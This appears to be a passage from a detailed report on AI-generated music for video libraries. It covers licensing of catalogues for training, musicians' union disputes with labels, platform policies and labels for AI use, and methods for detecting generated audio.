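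Höglund backed the November reorganisation and, as a board member, endorsed the April strategy, again saying that AI would enhance human creativity and never replace it. He seems to have thought the new plan was consistent with what he had said at Adapt's launch. The evidence doesn't suggest that he opposed generated music and had to leave before the company could sell it.

The company then moved into video. The Drop's *Epidemic adds video capability with Blenda Labs acquisition* (2026) reported on 5 July that Epidemic Sound had bought Blenda Labs, a Stockholm firm that uses AI tools under human direction to make animation and other video. Blenda Labs' founder, Erik Wahlberg, became chief executive of the whole group in October. His official biography describes his task as uniting the group's businesses in a single AI-powered storytelling platform, of which soundtracks are one part.

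In August 2026, Epidemic Sound's guide to AI music still described what the company would do "if we ever do choose to explore an AI music offering", four months after the company had announced that it would offer fully generated audio. Probably nobody had updated the text, since the guide also gave a figure of 2.5 billion daily plays, while the company had been advertising more than 3 billion since at least September 2025.

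The guide's description of what was on sale was still roughly right, though. In early September, the tools menu on the company's home page, Epidemic Sound's *Bring your story to life*, listed Studio, Voiceovers, Assistant, Adapt and Labs, but no music generator. There is no sign of a launch between then and early December. The delay is probably not technical, because the engineers' experiment shows that the company already had a model that could generate music from text by April.

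### How close the two companies are

PetaPixel's comparison was fair in March 2026 as far as the catalogues went. Epidemic Sound told customers that month, on a help page titled *Origin of our music*, that "We only have human-created music on our platform", and Read told his customers much the same.

But the products already differed. Adapt had been available for six months, and on 4 March Epidemic Sound (2026) had announced an updated version inside its main platform. A subscriber could download a track with generated drums and bass. Audiio's nearest tool, Elements, separates the parts of a recording but doesn't make new ones, and a track with generated parts would probably fail Read's test of being "crafted by human hands". The companies' AI voice tools differed in the same way, because Epidemic Sound's generates speech from text, while Audiio's needs someone to perform the words.

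The promises differed even more. Read's promise covered the future as well as the present, while Epidemic Sound only described its catalogue as it was and never promised to keep generated music out of it. Anyone who treated the two statements as equivalent in March would have thought in April that Epidemic Sound had broken its word, although its commitments had always allowed what it announced.

Since April the companies have been moving in opposite directions, although so far it is mostly Epidemic Sound's product plans that have changed. If it launches a music generator, the second commitment will deserve the most attention. Adapt's payments work because every adapted track is based on an artist's original. A fully generated track has no original, so there is no obvious person to pay for each download. The company could divide a pool of money among everyone whose music trained the model,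 but it has not said whether it will.

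## The case for generated music and for licensing catalogues to train it

Sonilo, a San Francisco start-up, sells a service that Epidemic Sound has announced but does not yet sell. A customer uploads a video, and Sonilo's model analyses the footage and generates a soundtrack of exactly the same length. The company also pays for the music it trains on. Its business depends on two claims that Audiio's supporters would dispute. The first is that generated music can serve video makers better than a library, and the second is that musicians gain more by licensing their work for training than by refusing. A filmmaker who loves what Suno makes and doesn't care how the company trained its models might accept only the first claim, while a songwriter might accept only the second, selling a training licence but disliking everything the model produces.

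### Music made for the scene

Library music is written before the film it is used in, so the editor has to find a track with roughly the right mood, then cut it to fit the scene or cut the scene to fit the music. A composer who writes for the finished film makes this unnecessary, but few people who make online videos can afford one. The best argument for generated music is that it gives them something closer to a commissioned score, with a change of mood where the story turns and an ending on the last frame. Sonilo (2026) describes finding, syncing and licensing music as one of the most time-consuming steps in video production, and designed its product to remove that step.

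This argument also weakens Read's point about lived experience. A songwriter in Audiio's catalogue may have written a song out of real grief, but she hasn't seen the film that an editor puts it in. The editor connects the song to the scene, and could do the same with a generated track. Read could reply that the feeling in her performance still comes through in someone else's story, but whether it does depends on what audiences hear.

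Generated music can also save advertisers a lot of money. SourceAudio is a Los Angeles platform through which broadcasters and agencies license music. Its co-founder, Andrew Harding, said in Music Business Worldwide's *‘We’re building the market-making infrastructure for the music business’* (2025) that advertising agencies were averaging 40 individual licences a month at around $2,000 each, or about $80,000 in total. An Audiio subscriber pays far less than that, so generated music would mostly save them time.

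Adobe includes a music generator in Firefly, its collection of AI tools. According to Adobe's help page *Generate music*, updated in August 2026, users pick tags for mood, style and purpose, set the energy, tempo and duration, and get four versions. They can upload a video first, and Firefly will then suggest a prompt that they can edit. They still have to listen to the results, but the search is shorter. Adobe warns that conflicting tags, such as "calm" with "heavy metal", can give unpredictable results.

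Sonilo claims that its users don't need a prompt because the video already contains the information needed to score it. This is doubtful, because a shot of a woman closing a door could belong to a comedy or to a drama about a marriage ending, and the footage may not show which. Adobe's editable prompt handles such cases better, and Sonilo's own technology can also take text prompts.

Google offers its Lyria models in the Gemini and Vids apps, and has added a more conversational tool. Roman (2026) announced in *ProducerAI* that the music platform of that name was joining Google Labs. A user can start with a request like "make a lofi beat" and then refine the song through further requests. Meanwhile, TechRadar's *'Great music is made by people'* reported in August 2026 that Suno was introducing download limits, watermarks and fingerprinting to stop people flooding streaming services. The download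 limits could also affect video makers, who need a file to use in their edits.

A customer also needs permission to use the music she generates, which a licensed training set does not give her. Sonilo's terms limit music from its Free and Creator plans to personal, non-commercial use, while its Pro and Premium plans include commercial rights. The Creator plan therefore doesn't cover a YouTuber's sponsored video. Adobe's instructions and Roman's announcement don't address commercial use, so a filmmaker would need to check the terms of her plan before publishing. Even a plan that allows commercial use may not give her a copyright she can enforce against someone who copies the track.

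### Music for people who can't play

Roman, who runs product management at Google Labs, writes that he has used ProducerAI to make birthday songs for people he loves and workout soundtracks for himself and his friends. Hardly anyone hires a composer for a workout soundtrack, so uses like these give people music they would otherwise have gone without and take little or no work from musicians.

Melnick's comparison with driving a marathon route doesn't apply here either, because a daughter who generates a song for her father's birthday needn't claim to be a musician. She wants a song with his name and his jokes in it, and no music library has one.

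Trained musicians use these tools too. Roman reports that Wyclef Jean used Lyria while developing his song "Back From Abu Dhabi", and that the rapper Lecrae and the duo The Chainsmokers belong to ProducerAI's community. Their involvement shows that the tools can be useful to people who already know how to make music, although Google chose musicians who like its product.

The argument from access is a good argument for generators existing, but Audiio doesn't have to sell one for people to use them. The argument is weaker for the businesses that Google and Adobe are trying to attract, because a company that needed background music for an advert could already get it cheaply from a library.

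### The libraries that Read may have meant

Read wrote that "others in our space" were moving toward AI-generated music. Epidemic Sound fits that description best, although it announced its plans three weeks after his letter. Shutterstock, which licenses photographs, video and music, instead licensed its music catalogue to Sonilo to train the model that generates Sonilo's soundtracks. TechIntelPro's *Sonilo and Shutterstock Partner for Licensed Video-to-Music AI* (2026) dates the deal to 12 May. SourceAudio had been selling training data for ten months when Read wrote his letter. The licensing company Audiosocket invites its artists to opt in to training and other generative AI uses.

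A company can supply an AI developer with training data without selling generated tracks to filmmakers. It is unconfirmed whether Artlist, Envato, Shutterstock or Storyblocks sell such tracks. Soundstripe says real artists make everything in its library.

The difference matters for Audiio because Read promised only that the music on his platform would be human-made. Audiio could license its whole catalogue to an AI developer and keep that promise, since customers would still be downloading only human-made tracks. Such a deal would be hard to reconcile with Read's assurance to musicians that "we are standing with you", but he didn't rule it out in the letter.

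### Whether refusing makes any difference

The usual argument for licensing is that developers will build these models anyway. Audiosocket's *Generative AI Addendum FAQ* tells artists that companies across the industry are already building and using such systems, and that the open questions are how this happens and whether artists are included fairly. If a musician's refusal won't stop a model from competing with her, refusing only loses her the fee.

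The experience of Wondera, an AI music company, supports this. Its founder, Bill Dafflon, said it spent a year in talks with major labels and publishers, found the rights too complicated, and bought music it could use immediately from SourceAudio instead. The delay didn't stop Wondera from getting training data. Suno trained its early models without asking permission, which shows that a developer may not need a willing seller.

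But the argument is much stronger for one musician than for musicians as a group. Local 802 AFM (2026), the New York branch of the American musicians' union, points out that a model needs millions of recordings, which gives musicians leverage if they act together. One guitarist who withholds her songs changes nothing, but if most of the industry did the same, developers would have to pay more, accept stricter terms or make do with worse data. Each musician can therefore be right to accept a small fee even though the group would do better by holding out.

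The major labels' experience is a reason not to accept a licensing deal too early. Universal and Warner sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. By the end of 2025, Universal had a paid licensing deal with Udio, and Warner had one with each company. Few songwriters can afford a lawsuit like that, although Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists’ proposed class action against Suno* (2026) reports that some independent artists are attempting one together. All rights holders' bargaining power depends heavily on whether courts let developers train on music without permission.

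### How a training licence works

Rights holders first opt in. According to SourceAudio's *A New Chapter in Music Licensing* (2025), participants can see the price, structure and intended use of every deal before deciding whether to join. Artists who enrol with Symphonic, a distributor for independent musicians, give broader permission, allowing it to evaluate and negotiate deals on their behalf. Symphonic (2026) tells artists that it can't guarantee that a developer will select their music or that they will earn anything.

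The seller then assembles a dataset. Harding said that AI companies need music with both the composition and the recording cleared, good sound, consistent descriptions, and more tracks than any single catalogue can supply. Models use the descriptions to learn what terms such as "slow piano" mean. SourceAudio offered 14 million tracks, 3 million sound effects and 200 sampled instruments at its launch in May 2025. Its buyers include ElevenLabs, an AI audio company that named SourceAudio its preferred partner for licensing training music. Jaybird Communications' *Billboard The Deals* also lists Native Instruments and Serato, which make software for musicians and DJs, so a training licence doesn't always help to build a competitor.

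SourceAudio pays rights holders either upfront or over the term of the agreement. It said that deals made in May 2025 brought participants over $1.35 million in new annual revenue, and that some catalogues were earning more than $100,000 a year. Spread evenly over 14 million tracks, the total would be about ten cents a track. The actual split must be much less even, because at most about 13 catalogues could have earned $100,000 each from that sum. Later that year, Music Business Worldwide put the new annual revenue from training licences at millions of dollars.

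Some companies want to base payment on how much each recording influences what the model generates. This is hard because a generated track comes with no record of the songs that influenced it. In principle, a developer could remove one song from the training data, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but doing this for millions of songs would be too expensive, and the change would usually be too small to measure. Practical systems therefore have to estimate influence, and musicians would have no easy way to check the estimates behind their payments. Sureel AI, a Warner-backed company that also works with Symphonic, says its technology goes beyond detecting resemblance and maps how particular works affect a model and its outputs. Interspace Music's *Sureel AI and Symphonic Partner to Monetize AI Music Usage* reports that payment will depend on how the model uses each work, but that the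 companies gave no further financial details.

The newest of these deals is between Sonilo and Symphonic. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that they announced it on 18 November and that it lets Sonilo train on recordings from artists and labels who opt in. Sonilo says it provides attribution reports to help identify and pay contributors. Neither company has disclosed the price or how many artists have joined.

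Symphonic's standard terms for AI licensing, which may differ from its terms for Sonilo, give artists 80% of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, with no minimum. If a developer paid Symphonic $100,000 for 50,000 tracks, and Symphonic deducted no costs and divided the money equally, each track would earn its artist $1.60.

Enrolment is optional, but the terms limit an artist's control. She must enrol her whole account, so she can't offer her old instrumentals and hold back her new album. She can't freely opt in and out during her distribution agreement, and dataset licences already issued can outlast that agreement. Symphonic warns that the use of music in training may be impossible to reverse. A sync licence for a film is also hard to undo once the film is out, but the film uses one song in one place, while a model can go on generating competing tracks for years.

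### When the owner agrees and the performers don't

Opt-in licensing assumes that whoever opts in has the right to agree for everyone on the recording, which is often doubtful. Hypebot notes that artists who use samples, licensed beats or outside collaborators may need further permission before they can approve training. SourceAudio's 14 million tracks raise the same question on a larger scale, because the company deals with the owners of more than 3,000 catalogues, many of them libraries and publishers. The figure counts tracks whose owners agreed, and gives little indication of how many composers, singers or drummers did.

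Sonilo says that the artists behind Shutterstock's catalogue consented to training and are paid. In the same announcement, Shutterstock's Jessica April spoke of "rights-cleared content" and of respecting creators and rights holders, but did not say that each artist had agreed. A library can clear the rights without asking composers again if it buys its tracks outright, as Epidemic Sound does, or if its contracts let it license the music for any purpose.

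Even artists with record contracts may not get to choose whether their recordings are used to train AI. Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* reports that 31 groups representing artists and songwriters objected in June 2026 to artists being opted in by default, and that clauses allowing labels to use recordings for AI training had begun to appear in contracts, particularly in Germany and France. In the United States, leading lawyers believe labels could instead rely on the broad licensing language already common in record deals, according to AXS TV.

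The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on an artists' rights blog, argues that owning a recording doesn't give a label every right that training involves. A performer may separately own a right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's identity. This argument is strong for a singer whose voice listeners would recognise in a model's output, but much weaker for the third violin on a film theme, whom nobody could identify from the sound.

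### The musicians' union and the labels

The violinist has a better claim under her union contract. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) has about 70,000 members in the United States and Canada, many of them session musicians, who play on other people's recordings for a fee. On 20 October 2026, the union launched a campaign called Human Made, Human Paid. Labor Heritage Foundation's *'Human Made, Human Paid'* (2026) reports that the union wants the major labels to give musicians the right to refuse AI training, transparent credit, and payment for AI use and the labels' licensing deals.

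The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) has a slogan that sounds like Audiio's, but its position is different. *Human Made Human Paid* (2026), the union's campaign website, states that the AFM is not fighting technology or tools for making music. A label could license recordings to Suno and still meet the union's three demands if it asked the session players for permission, credited them and paid them. The AFM therefore accepts much of the case for licensing, but objects that the labels have left out the people who played the music.

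It is also suing over the deals already made. In June 2026 it accused Universal and Warner of breaching the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, which covers union musicians on major-label recordings. The dispute is over the agreement's "new use" clause, which Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026) explains. If a label uses a recording for a purpose outside the agreement, it must pay the musicians as if it had hired them again to record for that purpose. The union agreement covering that kind of session sets the fee.

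No union agreement covers AI training. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit* reports that Warner argues the clause therefore "has nothing to point to" and creates no right to payment. The AFM replies that the clause applies to every new use. It argues that labels gained the freedom in 1999 to reuse recordings in ways nobody had yet thought of, and agreed to pay musicians in return.

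On the labels' reading, the clause protects musicians least when a use is truly new, which is when they most need it. On the union's reading, a court might have to set a price for something that neither side had priced, and the union's lawyer conceded at a hearing in July that the contract contains no rate for AI. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, the union tries to get around this by arguing that the contract's existing rates for sampling could apply to part of what the AI companies do, and that the labels had to notify the union of the deals whether or not they owed any money.

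Universal's lawyer agreed that the company must sit down with the union or the artists and work out what they will receive, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*. Judge Edgardo Ramos had summarised Universal's view that way after asking why it shouldn't pay the people who made the music. That position is narrower than the one Houghton (2026) attributes to the labels in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, which is that human creators were entitled to nothing. Universal also said in a statement that its AI agreements ensure payment for "artists and songwriters", a phrase that leaves out most session musicians.

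That statement came in August, before the campaign, and the labels do not appear to have replied to the campaign separately. Talks on a new agreement with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume on 3 November. There is no report of their outcome or of a ruling on the labels' requests to dismiss the lawsuit. If Judge Ramos lets the case continue, the labels may have to disclose their AI contracts and which recordings they handed over. If he dismisses it, the musicians will have to win payment through bargaining.

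Neither result would directly help most of the people whose music is used in videos. The agreement covers major-label recordings, but libraries and distributors such as Symphonic rely largely on independent ones. A drummer paid a flat fee for a day's work on an independent album has only the terms she signed that day, and she may never find out if the album's owner enrols it for AI training.

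## Where a tool ends and a generated track begins

Nearly every company that refuses generated music accepts some use of AI, so each has to decide how much to allow. Their published rules set different limits, and some companies look mainly at who performed the recording while others look mainly at who wrote the music. As a result, one company can accept a track that another rejects.

### Five invented tracks

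Five hypothetical tracks show different ways of using AI. In the first, a songwriter writes, plays and sings a song and uses AI only for mastering, the final adjustment of loudness and tone. In the second, a band records its own song over a drum part that a model generated. In the third, a songwriter writes the words and melody and plays the guitar, but a generated voice sings. In the fourth, a producer generates a complete song, then hires musicians to re-record it note for note, so no generated audio remains. In the fifth, someone types a single prompt and submits the result unchanged.

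Audiio's rule is a few words in Read's letter. CDM, a music technology site, reproduced Bandcamp's rule the day after Bandcamp announced it. TIDAL, EmuBands, MusicHub and Subvert explain theirs on their own websites. None of these companies has ruled on the invented tracks, so the outcomes in the table are interpretations of the wording. "Unclear" means that the rule doesn't cover the track or can be read more than one way.

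| Company | Wording | AI mastering | Generated drums | Generated voice | Re-recorded by musicians | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiio | Promises tracks "crafted by human hands" | Probably accepted | Probably refused | Probably refused | Unclear | Refused |
| Bandcamp | Refuses music and audio generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI | Probably accepted | Unclear | Probably refused | Probably refused | Refused |
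| Subvert | Requires that a person "originated the creative content" | Accepted | Unclear | Accepted if the voice is the artist's own or its owner consented | Refused | Refused |
| MusicHub | Refuses recordings in which generated audio is "a substantial or predominant part" | Accepted | Accepted in a supporting role | Refused | Probably accepted | Refused |
| EmuBands | Refuses music that is "wholly or predominantly AI-generated" | Accepted | Probably accepted | Probably accepted | Unclear | Refused |
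| TIDAL | Acts only on recordings that are "wholly generated" | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Unpaid, then banned from 9 December 2026 |

All six companies object to the one-prompt track, and none is likely to object to AI mastering. They disagree about everything in between.

### The performance or the composition

MusicHub and Subvert reach opposite results on the generated voice and the re-recorded song. MusicHub wants to keep out releases in which AI does "the majority of the audible creative work", and it refuses any recording with a generated lead vocal, so it would turn away the songwriter who wrote every word and note of her song. It would probably accept the producer's track, because nothing the listener hears came from a model. If MusicHub rejected the track by mistake, the producer could appeal with phone videos of his musicians performing their parts. The videos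 would show who played the melody but not who wrote it. However, he would also have to fill in a form about his use of AI, and might have to lie on it.

Subvert would accept the songwriter's track if she had trained the voice model only on her own singing, or had the voice owner's documented consent. A synthetic voice based on no particular person would meet neither condition. Subvert would refuse the producer's track because AI wrote the music, and the company does not count selecting or lightly editing generated material as originating it. Both companies will consider exceptions for disabled musicians, so a songwriter who physically cannot sing could ask either to accept a generated voice.

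A recorded song has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and platforms disagree about whether to judge both. MusicHub mostly judges the recording, while Subvert judges the composition as well. TIDAL judges only the recording and states that it will take no action on AI-generated compositions. An earlier version of its help page referred to AI-generated "music" throughout, which left it unclear whether compositions were covered. TIDAL's narrower rule is easier to apply, because software can check a recording for generated audio, but there is none to find when musicians have replayed an AI-generated composition. However, the rule falls short of TIDAL's stated aim of directing royalties to works "directly produced, written, and performed by people".

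A music library has more reason than a streaming service to ask how a track was composed, because it licenses both the composition and the recording to its customers. Audiosocket, one of Audiio's competitors, refuses fully AI-generated tracks for this reason. The company tells musicians in *Do you accept AI generated music?* that it must be able to confirm and protect all the rights in a track, so the music must be copyrightable. Hiring a band to play an AI-generated melody would give the library a human recording, but the melody would still be AI-generated.

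Read's letter leaves unclear whether Audiio would accept the producer's song. The musicians who re-recorded it used their hands, and a good singer can bring lived experience to words she didn't write. But if "human perspective" includes starting with something to say, the song lacks it. Audiio would need to choose between these readings before it could tell a musician whether to submit the track.

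### How much is a substantial part?

The importance of a generated drum part depends on the music around it. MusicHub accepts a generated kick-drum pattern as a supporting element, but not a generated "main groove". Drums are usually in the background of a folk song, but the groove may be most of the appeal of a house track, so the same drum part could be acceptable in one and not the other. Bandcamp's "substantial part" standard has the same problem, which is more serious because Bandcamp reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI-generated".

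CDM supported Bandcamp's ban and thought the wording "substantial part" was probably wise, but pointed out that Bandcamp hadn't defined generative AI. Experimental musicians have long released music on Bandcamp that they composed partly by chance or with software, and some have trained their own neural networks. Even Vocaloid, a singing synthesiser many years older than the current generators, now uses machine learning.

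Subvert accepts music made with older kinds of algorithm, such as a Markov chain, which picks each note according to probabilities that depend on the notes before it. The artist must be able to describe the process and show meaningful involvement in the result. Subvert prohibits work that gets its creative content from deep-learning systems such as Suno, though artists who trained a model entirely on their own music can petition for an exception. This is a sensible way to exclude models trained on other people's work without permission, but it works less well as a test of human authorship, since a person may not have chosen any of the notes in a Markov-chain melody either.

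Traxsource, a download store for house music, uses almost the same words as Audiio but seems to mean something stricter. EDM Is Life's *Traxsource to label music as human-made or AI-assisted across platform* dates its new labels to 1 July 2026. According to Traxsource's *The AI policy and Labeling*, a "Human-Made" tag marks "fully human creations", while tracks that artists made with the help of AI tools carry an "AI-assisted" label. Read literally, that would deny the "Human-Made" tag to a song that a person wrote and performed but mastered with AI, although MusicHub and Subvert both treat AI mastering as ordinary production. Traxsource may not intend this, but a filmmaker who saw "human-made" on both sites could not tell whether it meant the same thing.

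### Labels in place of a ban

A company can avoid some of these decisions by accepting a track, telling buyers how the artist made it and letting them choose. LabelRadar, where musicians submit tracks to record labels, asks whether generative AI made most, some or none of the track. Its *Generative AI Submission Policy* explains that the answer helps match the track to labels' preferences. A music library could do the same with a search filter. An advertising agency whose client objects to AI could exclude every track with generated elements, and a student making a short film could ignore the filter.

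The most ambitious attempt at a common label came on 10 July 2026, when eight organisations proposed a voluntary system for sound recordings. They included IFPI, which represents the recording industry worldwide, its American counterpart RIAA, the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) sets out two categories:

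- An "AI-Generated" recording is one in which generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements". Examples are a generated lead vocal, a generated key instrumental performance and music made entirely from a prompt.
- An "AI-Assisted" recording is one that people substantially created, with generative AI supplying some expressive elements. People must have performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments.

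Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* describes the suggested icons as a capital "AI" for the first category and a lower-case "ai" for the second. The organisations also want the information included in each recording's metadata so that different services can display it.

The song with the generated voice would carry the same label as the one-prompt track, even though a person wrote the song and played the guitar. The organisations said the labels would separate "wholly AI recordings" from those where artists used AI "in limited ways", but this song fits neither description. The producer's re-recorded song would carry no label, because the system does not yet cover lyrics or composition. Schmahl pointed out the same gap on the music technology site Gearnews. The band's song would be "AI-Assisted" unless the drums counted as a key performance, so the problem of the folk song and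 the house track remains.

The system also has no label for recordings made without generative AI, so a missing label could mean either that people made the whole recording or that nobody disclosed the AI. For a customer looking for human-made music, it is much less useful than Traxsource's system, which marks such music directly.

The July announcement doesn't specify who decides which label a recording gets, or what happens if the label is wrong. The organisations promised to work out the details with streaming services, distributors and standards bodies. Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) reported that the streaming services' trade body, the Digital Media Association, wanted creators, owners and distributors to supply accurate information. Suno supported transparency but argued that AI developers alone shouldn't decide how listeners see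 it. By 13 July, no major streaming service had announced plans to adopt the labels.

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) was quicker, and attached penalties to the categories. DW's *Australia's music chart bars fully AI-generated music* (2026) reports that from the chart dated 31 August, ARIA can remove an ineligible track, withdraw its sales accreditations and revoke a number one award. Artists can challenge an exclusion and submit evidence. Despite DW's headline, the bar also covers some partly generated music, because ARIA uses the July definition, under which a generated lead vocal is enough to make a recording "AI-Generated". These penalties make the "AI-Generated" label work as a ban, and an artist can lose a place in the charts because of vague terms like "primary portion".

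Streaming services have also set their own thresholds. Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) reports that Apple will require a tag whenever AI created "a material portion" of the content, and that it planned to start showing listeners a "Made With AI" label later that year. The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs* noted that Apple hadn't explained how it would enforce the rule. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) explains that Spotify's "AI Persona" badge concerns the artist's public identity. Spotify has separate, voluntary credits for how artists used AI in the music. A real person who generates every song from a prompt could therefore avoid the badge. The band with generated drums might need a tag at Apple, count as "AI-Assisted" under the July system and have no label at TIDAL.

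The law firm Venable (2026) argues that an "AI" or "not AI" label is too crude, because an artist may use AI for the lyrics, the vocals, the mixing or only the artwork. It would prefer a description of how AI was involved that stays with the music from its creation to the listener. This would suit music libraries, since an editor could filter by a simple category and open the details only for the few tracks she is considering. The description would also have to record changes made after release, because if a customer uses Epidemic Sound's Adapt to replace the drums, the artist's original description no longer fits the file she downloads.

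### TIDAL's refusal to pay

For about five months, TIDAL accepted fully AI-generated music but tagged it and paid no royalties on it. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reported on the policy, which TIDAL published on 29 June 2026. TIDAL also barred such tracks from direct sales to fans and expected distributors to identify them before delivery. Listeners could turn off all tagged music, and artists could appeal mistaken tags.

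TIDAL told 404 Media that a track counted as wholly AI-generated only if generative AI had made every component. TIDAL acknowledges on its help page that a track that is "99% AI-generated (or less)" may stay unlabelled. Under the policy's wording, someone could generate a song, add a tambourine part by hand and collect the same royalties per play as a band that recorded everything itself. TIDAL set the threshold this high because detection is imperfect and it wanted to avoid punishing real musicians by mistake. That seems the right priority, since a wrongly tagged musician loses income she has earned, but the high threshold made the rule easy to get around.

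Few uploaders probably left TIDAL out, because most generated tracks had no listeners and would have earned nothing under any policy, and because distributors send the same track to many services at once. TIDAL's November ban has the same threshold, so it apparently wouldn't cover the song with the tambourine.

Refusing to pay for generated tracks would work even less well at a music library. If Audiio accepted them without paying for them, it would keep the whole fee whenever a customer licensed one. That would give it a financial reason to rank them first in its search results, ahead of work by the musicians it had promised to stand with.

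### Choosing between a ban and a label

A ban is easier for customers to understand. A filmmaker using Audiio doesn't have to read credits or set a filter, and she can tell a client in one sentence where the music came from. But someone at Audiio still has to decide whether the ban covers the generated drums and the re-recorded song, and neither musicians nor customers can predict the decision.

AI-use labels would show customers how musicians made those borderline tracks, but only if the musicians disclose it, and many have a reason not to. LabelRadar warns users that record labels can't commercially release tracks that AI primarily generated, so admitting that a track fits that description will usually end its chances. For repeated or severe cases of false disclosure, LabelRadar mentions account warnings or suspension.

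But a ban depends on honesty too, and gives musicians less reason to be honest. If Audiio refuses every track with a generated part, a band that admits its drums were generated loses the sale. If Audiio labelled the track instead, the band might lose only the customers who care. Unless a detector can reliably find one generated part in a human recording, a strict ban will mostly catch people who tell the truth. Traxsource itself called accurate detection of such hybrid work "nearly impossible" in an earlier statement, *Our Position on AI Music*.

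In February, CMS described music platforms as splitting into two camps, those that ban generated music and those that label it. Traxsource now does both, removing fully AI-generated tracks and labelling AI-assisted ones, and Stereogum reports that Beatport, another download store, announced the same policy in August. This is probably the best arrangement for a music library, because it keeps out the one-prompt tracks that all six companies object to and gives the band a reason to admit to its generated drums. Audiio could adopt it without accepting any fully AI-generated music. But it would then have to say which of its tracks are "Human Made" and which had some help from AI, and Read promised that all of them are "Human Made".

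## Whether a platform can tell generated music from human music

Audiio can ban or label a generated drum part only if someone first detects it. Read told customers that detection software helps ensure every track is human-made. Such software can be extremely accurate on unaltered tracks from generators its developers have studied. It is much less accurate on altered audio and tracks from unfamiliar generators, where it tends to misclassify generated music as human-made.

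### The traces a decoder leaves

The best-understood method looks for marks left by the decoder, the part of a generative model that turns its internal representation of the audio into a sound wave, and doesn't judge the music itself. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by researchers at the streaming service Deezer, proves mathematically why many decoders leave these marks.

A decoder turns a short list of numbers into a much longer one in stages, because a second of CD-quality sound needs 44,100 numbers. At each stage, many decoders lengthen the list by inserting zeros between the existing numbers, then blend them with a small filter whose values the model learned in training. Engineers call this step a deconvolution.

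The regular spacing of the zeros causes the marks. Suppose one stage receives 1,000 numbers a second and has to produce 8,000, so it inserts seven zeros after each number. If the incoming numbers were all 1, the result would be a 1 followed by seven zeros, over and over, which is a pulse that repeats 1,000 times a second. A regular pulse contains a tone at its own rate and at multiples of that rate. This one has tones at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz (cycles per second), and 4,000 is the highest frequency that 8,000 numbers a second can represent. In general, a stage that receives f numbers a second and multiplies them by k leaves peaks at these frequencies:

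n × f, for n = 0, 1, …, ⌊k/2⌋

When k is 8 there are five peaks, counting the one at zero.

The numbers inside a network usually have an average above or below zero, and that constant part behaves like a row of 1s. The filter that follows is unlikely to remove the resulting peaks. It has only a few adjustable values, often three, five or seven, so it can make broad changes to the balance of frequencies but can't cut out many narrow peaks. The next stage copies the peaks it receives and adds its own, so the finished track has a regular pattern of faint peaks that people usually can't hear.

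The pattern depends on the decoder's design, not on the music used to train it. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same design produced peaks in the same places whichever of three music collections it was trained on. A model trained entirely on licensed songs would therefore leave the same pattern as one of the same design trained on scraped songs.

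Guitars and voices also produce regularly spaced tones, but these move with the melody, while the decoder's peaks stay at the same frequencies. The Deezer researchers' detector averages the strength of each frequency over time, subtracts the smooth background and examines the narrow peaks that remain. It exceeded 99% accuracy in several tests, and the researchers found the peaks in music from Suno and Udio as well as from open-source models.

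A simple frequency analysis can miss the evenly spaced peaks in generated music when the music is dense. To show the peaks clearly, *MUSEBENCH* (2026) passed a single click through EnCodec, a widely used system for compressing and decoding audio. A click contains every frequency equally, yet the output had regular ripples. The paper also ran a second frequency analysis on the results of the first, which turned the peaks in generated music into obvious spikes.

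### Software trained on examples

Other detectors are classifiers, which learn to separate human from generated music by comparing many examples of each. They can learn the wrong difference. If the human examples are mostly classical and the generated ones mostly pop, a classifier can score well by recognising classical music.

Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, avoided this by making every artificial example from a human one. They ran each of 25,000 human-made tracks, in 16 genres, through nine versions of the systems that generators use to compress and decode audio. The copies had the same notes, performance and file quality as the originals, so the classifier could only learn what the decoder had done to the sound. Using snippets of less than a second, it was right 99.8% of the time on tracks kept out of the training. It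 also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from 50 tracks that the model MusicGen had generated from text.

*SONICS* (2024) instead used complete songs from Suno and Udio, 32 seconds to four minutes long. *Melody or Machine* (2025) puts the SONICS dataset at over 97,000 tracks, or 4,751 hours, split evenly between human and generated songs. It also notes that the songs are all in English, mostly with male singers, and that the generated ones come from only two companies. A music library also needs to check instrumentals, which are quite different from the songs in this dataset.

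### Watermarks

Some developers, including Google with Lyria, hide a watermark in everything their models generate. A watermark can give much clearer evidence than the traces a decoder leaves by accident, because the developer designs it to be recognisable and a human recording is very unlikely to contain it by chance.

A platform needs access to a checker for each developer's watermark, and a track without a watermark may come from a model that doesn't add one. Afchar and colleagues thought watermarks could stop most casual users from passing off generated music, but called the technique far from flawless. If Audiio found a watermark, it would have good reason to question the musician, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that she made the track.

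### Altered audio and unfamiliar generators

Afchar and colleagues did not trust their classifier's 99.8% accuracy, so they altered the test tracks in eight ways that ordinary users might. Accuracy stayed above 96% for two of the alterations, fell to 89% for a third, and fell to between 58% and 74% for the other five. Human recordings made up half of the score, so a detector that called everything human would get 50%. In the worst case, the classifier recognised 99.7% of the human recordings but caught only about 17% of the artificial copies.

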